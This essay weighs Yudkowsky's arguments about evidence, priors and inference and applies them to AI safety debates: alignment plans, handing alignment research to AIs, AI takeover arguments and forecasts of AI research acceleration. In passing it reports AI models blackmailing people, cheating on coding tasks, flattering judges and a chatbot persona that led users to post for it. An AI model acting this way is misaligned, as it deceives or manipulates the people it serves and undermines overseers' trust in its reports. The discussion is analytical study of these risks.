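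Yudkowsky says something similar about people in his July 2008 essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. He argues that natural selection would have quickly eliminated brains that expected a thing to become less likely the more often it happened. But evolution also gives him reasons to distrust his brain, which evolved for life on the savanna and not for mathematics.

The same essay applies the Second Law to circular reasoning. Suppose someone writes on a sheet of paper that everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. If one could learn the mass of helium this way, one could make a true map of the universe in a living room with the blinds drawn. Yudkowsky says this would violate the Second Law "by generating information from nowhere". The data-processing inequality is enough to rule it out, since nothing on the paper depends on helium.

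Priors, the probabilities a reasoner starts with, are a harder problem. Yudkowsky admits that the rules of Bayesian updating do not by themselves solve the problem of induction, the question of why past experience should be a guide to the future. In his example, someone draws three red balls and six white ones from an urn, and the chance that the next ball is red depends on the prior. If the urn-maker chose the proportion of red balls at random, with every proportion equally likely, the chance is 4/11. If the urn started with ten balls of each colour, seven of the eleven left are red, so the chance is 7/11.

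He also imagines creatures who think that whatever has worked before is less likely to work again. When someone asks why they keep using a rule that always fails, they reply that it has never worked for them before. Evidence will not change their minds. Yudkowsky's solution is to examine his own assumptions with the best reasoning he has, though that reasoning rests on those same assumptions. He accepts that this is circular, but argues that, unlike the sheet of paper, it gives a plausible causal account of how a brain could come to match the world.

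The story is plausible only to someone who already trusts induction, since the case for natural selection rests on it. Thermodynamics cannot help here, because it also depends on a prior. The first post's conclusion that a demon with blind faith will almost certainly fail depends on treating the water's possible states as equally likely. In his later interview with Horgan, Yudkowsky said more carefully that a well-calibrated belief that something is 99% probable requires "sufficiently good priors and sufficiently strong evidence". This version is more defensible, but it lets an opponent claim to have better priors.

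### Mathematics with the blinds drawn

Mathematicians find things out without observing them. Yudkowsky sets logical truths aside in the first post, and his definition of evidence would not cover them anyway, because 7 is prime in every possible state of the world. In information theory, a fact that could not have been otherwise has zero entropy, so no belief can have mutual information with it.

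Theories of knowledge based on causes or information have the same gap. Goldman limited his to empirical facts. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske proposed that someone knows a fact if information about that fact causes their belief. A signal carries the information only if it raises the probability of the fact to 1 from something lower. Necessary truths have a probability of 1 from the start, so no signal can carry information about them. (Dretske's standard is also stricter than Yudkowsky's. After seventeen beeps, the lottery player still would not know that the combination was the winner.)

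In *Mathematical Truth* (1973), Paul Benacerraf argued that if numbers are abstract objects outside space and time, they cannot cause anything, so on a causal theory of knowledge nobody could know about them. Many philosophers reject the causal theory, so Hartry Field restated the problem without it in *Realism, Mathematics and Modality* (1989). He argued that anyone who thinks numbers are abstract objects must explain why mathematicians' beliefs about them are nearly always true. This is close to Yudkowsky's demand for a causal explanation. Field's own answer was to deny that numbers exist.

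The exemption also matters outside pure mathematics, because no real reasoner sees every consequence of what they know. Someone who has never worked out the first hundred decimals of pi has one chance in 10^100 of guessing them all, but a careful calculation can justify near certainty about them without any observation of the outside world.

Computer scientists have tried to measure what such a reasoner gains. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but are useless to someone who cannot decrypt them. The paper defines predictive V-information, which counts only what a given class V of predictors can extract from the data. By this measure, computation can "create usable information", which violates the data-processing inequality. With no limit on computation,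 the measure equals ordinary mutual information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar case about learning from data. Its measure, epiplexity, captures the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn and leaves out whatever looks random to that observer, such as the output of a pseudorandom number generator.

Neither measure refutes the original inequality, since codebreakers never get more out of a message than its sender put in. But the first post ends with a request for the specific step that supplies knowledge of the unseen, and a codebreaker can't point to one, because the evidence came in with the message and the later steps only made it readable. A long argument with no new observations may therefore justify a large change of mind if the data already determine the answer.

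### Information is not yet knowledge

The codebreaker's problem also shows that mutual information is not enough for knowledge. The rings of an oak share many bits with the rainfall of past summers, but the oak doesn't know how much it rained. If a man says "even" whenever a number is odd and "odd" whenever it is even, his answers share a full bit with the number, but they are always wrong. He could not learn from them whether the number is odd or even, though someone who knew about his habit could.

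One could call any correlation knowledge and accept that the oak has some. This definition is simple and easy to state in physical terms, but it leaves out most of what people want from a true belief, which is the ability to act on it. Dretske tried to distinguish knowledge from correlation by requiring that the information cause a belief, and an oak has no beliefs. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that information be necessary for reliable accuracy about contingent facts, meaning those that could have been otherwise.

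### Does another gear always make things worse?

Yudkowsky claims in the second post that "Each extra detail in your argument necessarily decreases the joint probability". This is true of premises that must all hold, unless the extra premise is already certain given the others. If an argument needs ten independent premises and each is 90% likely, the chance that all ten hold is about 35%. If the argument is valid, its conclusion is at least that likely, and may be more likely, because it could be true even if some premises are false.

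Independent lines of support have the opposite effect. The lottery player's boxes are extra details too, but each beep multiplies the odds that the combination is the winner by four. This depends on the boxes erring independently. If the second box just repeats the first, its beep adds nothing. A person with ten arguments for a conclusion therefore has to ask whether the conclusion needs all of them or any one would be enough, and whether they share a source of error.

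Length alone doesn't weaken a deduction either. Processing can lose information, but it doesn't have to. In Xie's example, the number of heads in a series of coin tosses contains as much information about the coin's bias as the full record does. If each step of a proof has a one in 100,000 chance of containing an error, a thousand-step proof has about a 1% chance of containing at least one, and checking can reduce that further.

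Yudkowsky defends a famous case of confidence in a long deduction. When someone asked Einstein what he would have said if observations had contradicted general relativity, he replied, "Then I would feel sorry for the good Lord; the theory is correct." In an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argues that this remark was less arrogant than it sounds, because Einstein needed a lot of evidence just to pick out the right equations from all the possible ones. It would be a strange coincidence if he had gathered only just enough to find them, so he probably had enough to be confident before the new test.

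This reasoning assumes that evidence led Einstein to the equations, which is easier to assume because his theory turned out to be correct. Physicists have been just as sure of elegant theories that failed. But unlike the inventor of the reactionless drive, who had only his spreadsheet, Einstein could at least point to observations that had gone into his theory, such as the orbit of Mercury, which Newton's theory did not quite predict.

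## What does the argument show about claims about AI?

Yudkowsky and people who share his fears have compared plans for making powerful AI safe to perpetual motion machines. At least one prominent sceptic has made the same comparison about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Mostly they want to see the step that would produce the claimed result, and hardly any of them are making a point about thermodynamics.

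### Plans for safe AI

Yudkowsky warned against hopeful thinking about AI in his August 2008 essay *Contaminated by Optimism*. People kept assuring him that an AI with arbitrary goals would treat humans well for its own reasons, for instance because human diversity would help it be creative. He asked whether, even if that were true, the AI would keep people in a nice house with air conditioning or in a tiny cell with life-support tubes. He advised against letting hope suggest ideas at all, because someone who has done that has probably already gone wrong.

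This warning is about psychology and doesn't depend on physics. One reader replied that ideas can come from anywhere, and that the mistake is to get attached to them. It's true that an idea's origin doesn't change how well the evidence supports it. But there are a huge number of possible AIs, and hope is a poor way to choose which ones to consider.

*Shell games* (2022), by the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (who posts as tsvibt), lists *Perpetual Motion Beliefs*, one of the 2008 posts, as related. It imagines questioning the inventor of a medieval perpetual motion wheel. The wheel's weights are supposed to sit further out on the way down than on the way up, so that the falling side always has more leverage. The inventor says that the weights slide outward sideways, which takes almost no work, and come back in at the bottom. But by then the wheel has to lift them. The inventor says a ramp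 does that, but the ramp also pushes back on the wheel, so each answer moves the missing work somewhere else.

It seems to tsvibt that some plans for alignment (getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend) hide intelligence or good judgement in the same way. Suppose a plan relies on an AI to solve problems that nobody yet understands. If the AI gains that understanding while it works, the author has to explain why this won't change what the AI is trying to do. If it gains the understanding in training, the author has to explain how training could prepare the AI for situations that training never included. An author can avoid giving either explanation by switching between the two answers.

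He adds that a good plan might also fail to give fixed answers, just as a building can stay up even though different beams carry the load when people move the furniture. One reviewer on the forum called the analogy cute but not deep, and warned that it proves little by itself. The reviewer has a point, because the analogy relies on conservation of energy, which guarantees that there must be an error somewhere in the inventor's calculations. Understanding isn't conserved in this way, since a machine can work out new things from data it already has.

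Yudkowsky used the perpetual motion comparison again in 2025, in a comment on AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer's proposal to hand safety research over to AIs. He asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could come to trust an AI's advice on alignment. He imagined that in 2020 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy wanted an AI that would honestly say if the foundation's forecast of human-level AI around 2050 was groundless. In his scenario, the foundation can train the AI only on its own writing, and its judges always give the prize to whoever reassures them. Yudkowsky guessed that a long paper that doesn't explain the key trick up front is like a perpetual motion machine so complicated that its inventor has lost track of the conservation laws, but he used this only as an analogy and did not apply the thermodynamic argument.

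Clymer answered with a chain of small steps. An AI that imitates a top researcher working for three months would build an imitation of the same researcher working for six, and so on up to decades. Each AI would have to judge only a slightly more capable successor. Yudkowsky compared this to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on. Clymer replied that the chain depends on trust, which each honest AI passes on to the next. He later said that he had chosen this scheme because it was easy to discuss, and that he actually expected developers to train AIs somewhat smarter than people, mostly on tasks with checkable answers. Another commenter summed this up as a hope that good performance on checkable tasks would carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check. Such carry-over is at least a candidate for the missing step,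 and experiments can test for it.

One reader rejected the comparison because he thought the evidence for thermodynamics exceeds the evidence against any alignment plan by billions or trillions of bits. He pointed to a 2023 exchange on X between the AI researcher Quintin Pope and Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who warns of AI catastrophe. Pope had called it "completely ridiculous" to equate speculation about AI with the evidence for thermodynamic laws. Shapira answered that he was asking what the plan was for getting behaviour that nobody knows how to verify, not claiming that thermodynamics forbids it. In the 2025 thread, others pointed out that Yudkowsky had not claimed impossibility either.

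An impossibility proof is much more powerful than asking for the missing step, because it lets a critic reject a design without reading it, as the Patent Office does with perpetual motion machines. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treat the conservation of energy as a prediction that no such machine will ever work. Without such a law, a critic has to read the plan and ask for the missing step. If its author can't supply that step, the author doesn't know why the plan would work. That is a good reason not to rely on the plan, but it doesn't prove that the plan would fail.

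Even a theorem may rule out less than it seems to. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of Bruce Edmonds, who showed that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. An algorithm could still do better than any human in every situation a human will ever meet.

The information bound on reasoning doesn't rule out Clymer's plan either. It limits what an AI can know given its data, and those data can include much more than its judges' opinions. Even Open Philanthropy's own writing might contain the facts needed for a better forecast. The problem is the judges' marks. Suppose an AI that reports what it believes and an AI that reports what the judges like to hear would get the same marks on every question. The marks then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the trainers can't use them to tell which AI they have. If the judges prefer reassurance, the AI that tells them what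 they like to hear will get higher marks. Yudkowsky's question therefore doesn't depend on thermodynamics. The plan has to include some observation that would come out differently for an honest AI.

### Superintelligence as a car without fuel

Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist at Cambridge, thinks believers in superintelligence resemble inventors of perpetual motion machines. In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*, a November 2025 blog post, he imagines carmakers in 1925 racing to build a car that needs no fuel, and wonders whether today's investors are doing the same. In a footnote, he narrows his target to a "superintelligence singularity", which usually means AI that keeps improving itself at an accelerating rate. Lawrence takes inspiration from Maxwell's demon and Landauer's principle but doesn't mention Yudkowsky.

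He set out the mathematics in a paper that same week. Lawrence (2025), in *The Inaccessible Game*, describes a system that nobody outside can observe. Three of his axioms come from earlier work and make the information lost in a process proportional to the fall in Shannon entropy. He adds a fourth, which under some further conditions keeps the sum of the variables' separate entropies constant:

I + H = C

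H is the joint entropy, and I measures how strongly the variables are correlated. Lawrence also postulates that H grows as fast as this constraint allows. For example, two coins that always match have 1 bit of entropy each, so C is 2, while H and I are both 1. Over time the correlation weakens until the coins are independent, when H is 2 and I is 0.

Lawrence uses these assumptions, and a restriction to one family of probability distributions, to derive equations of motion with a reversible and an irreversible part, much like those in an established theory of non-equilibrium thermodynamics. He also derives a link between energy and entropy in very large systems. His list of results includes no limit on intelligence or self-improvement. In the blog post he admits that the work is "still a long way from its destination". A few lines later he has "no doubt" that the promise of superintelligence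 is as silly as that of perpetual motion, but nothing he derived supports that confidence.

Landauer's principle doesn't support it either. An AI company buys electricity and chips and collects data, so it is not a closed system. Landauer's minimum is also far below the energy that computers already use.

### Doom without evidence

Other critics have demanded evidence from Yudkowsky himself. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and his colleague Nate Soares argue that AIs trained by anything like current methods will have goals alien to ours, and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu ask for evidence of this in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), though they don't mention perpetual motion. In the book's chapter on why AIs would have alien goals, they count about 800 words of dialogue between fictional aliens, over 1,400 words about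 an imaginary AI company, and effectively no empirical research.

The book's online appendix lists real cases, such as the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and other models blackmailing people or cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are human vices, so they fit a theory of human drives better. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on "long chains of abstract reasoning rather than empirical observation". Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about the inventor of the reactionless drive.

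A commenter called S.K. defended the book line by line on LessWrong. S.K. argued that OpenAI's GPT-4o showed a drive that is hardly human when it developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post about it on Reddit, and that no attacker was needed to provoke Grok's outburst, which followed instructions an employee had written. S.K. also argued that the fact that current AIs don't plot to kill everyone proves little, because none of them could yet take over or survive without people. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum added that logical arguments also count, since some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AIs are very capable.

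If weak AIs would behave well whether or not powerful ones would, the good behaviour of weak AIs has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and gives Barnett and his co-authors little support. Yudkowsky and Soares get no support from it either, so their confidence needs another basis. They write that many goals could lead an AI to act nicely, and that most of these would have bad results once the AI pursued them with full force. They conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours.

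That conclusion depends on the assumption that training selects among possible goals more or less blindly. Physicists have good reason to treat equal volumes of phase space as equally likely when they predict what a glass of water will do, but nobody has a comparable way to count goals. Barnett and colleagues compare the argument to suspecting a co-worker who brings in homemade cookies, on the grounds that most possible motives for sharing cookies are not generous. They also argue that training is far from blind, because it adjusts every parameter of a network directly, while evolution could shape the brain only through the genome.

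Their own optimism also depends on an untested inference. They point out that OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as the company found and fixed problems, but none of those models was powerful enough to resist being fixed.

### What could an AI learn from a falling apple?

Yudkowsky's arguments about AI also depend on how much a superintelligence could infer from very little data, a question he addressed in his story *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker in code, one bit per second. The message is a picture of another universe, about half a megabyte in size. Ten years later a second picture arrives, and then a third. People work out much of the other universe's physics from these few pictures. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the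 third frame of a falling apple.

Yudkowsky accepts that the available evidence limits how much a mind can learn. He writes that each new bit can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining probability, and that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. But he argues that humans come nowhere near this limit. A single uncompressed webcam image of 640 by 480 pixels contains over 7 million bits, while the equations of general relativity fit on a few lines.

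The computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that most of those bits are about the wrong things. The first few frames would reveal a lot, perhaps including that the apple is a solid object accelerating downwards, but the twenty-first would add almost nothing to the first twenty. Under Newton's theory, apples also attract each other, but the force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is roughly 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each about a nanometre in ten seconds. (The essay gives a tenth of that distance because of an arithmetic error that doesn't affect the argument.) The force of a gentle breeze is billions of times greater. A simpler explanation for what the AI saw would be that the camera was on an accelerating spaceship. At the end, titotal reveals that the essay's pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made with software that included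 neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

The two writers disagree partly because titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the AI would consider general relativity fairly likely. Yudkowsky wrote only that it would be "under direct consideration", perhaps behind Newton's theory. An AI could think of the theory through computation alone, but would need observations that favour it to have reason to believe it. Yudkowsky notes that Riemann invented the geometry before Einstein needed it. For a falling apple, Newton's and Einstein's predictions differ by something like one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. The likelihood ratio between the two theories, given three frames, is therefore almost exactly 1, and the AI would have no more reason to believe Einstein's than before it saw the apple.

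Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test with much better data, described in "It's Soon" (The Free Press Journal, October 2026). Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The model could read about special relativity, the anomaly in Mercury's orbit and precise experiments showing that all bodies fall at the same rate. Success would show how much a machine can get out of existing observations, but it would not refute titotal, because astronomers and physicists had spent centuries making those observations. The testers would also have to word their questions carefully, since telling the model that a better theory of gravity exists would give it a hint that Einstein never had.

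Mathematics is different because a proof needs no new observations. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported that month in "Why would you ruin your career?". That is about a century of work for a single agent, and none of it required observing a fluid, because the result is about the equations. Only experiments can show whether real water follows those equations at extreme speeds.

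### Testing a forecast

Forecasts about AI are claims about the world, so it is fair to ask what observations support them. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) says that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

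The main observation came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and had sent staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved on a benchmark index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI is speeding up progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Under Kokotajlo's model, a figure that high had a less than 4% chance. The estimate also weakens Lawrence's comparison to a car without fuel, because such a car would not have got even part of the way.

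A likelihood ratio, unlike the 4%, compares the probability of the speed-up if the superhuman researcher arrives in 2027 with its probability otherwise. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a forecaster's probability for 2027 rises from 25% to 67%, the odds go from 3 to 1 against to 2 to 1 in favour, which requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6. A speed-up that had a 9% chance if the researcher arrives in 2027 and a 1.5% chance otherwise would provide that ratio, and would still have been a surprise.

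But the forecasters observed METR's report, not the speed-up itself. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large 80% of the time if it were real. The report's value as evidence then depends heavily on how often METR would report such a speed-up if it weren't real.

| Chance of a false alarm | Likelihood ratio of the report | Probability of arrival in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 67% |
| 1% | 3.7 | 55% |
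| 10% | 1.5 | 33% |

The real chance of a false alarm is hard to judge. METR would not be surprised if the overall speed-up were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's testimony, which is still evidence because METR's staff saw the data.

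People become more confident again when they move from today's speed to next year's AI. Lifland and colleagues get a date in the second half of 2027 by extending the recent rate of progress linearly, and the same date by extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated. Extending what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028. These results roughly agree, but they are not independent, because each assumes that a recent trend will continue and they rely heavily on data from one company. Cotra (2026) states this assumption in the subtitle of *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, where superintelligence within a year follows only "if acceleration compounds".

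The group's earlier extrapolations predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had reached about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The new forecast will be easy to check the same way. If acceleration compounds, a repeat of METR's assessment in 2027 should find AI speeding up progress by much more than 1.7 times.
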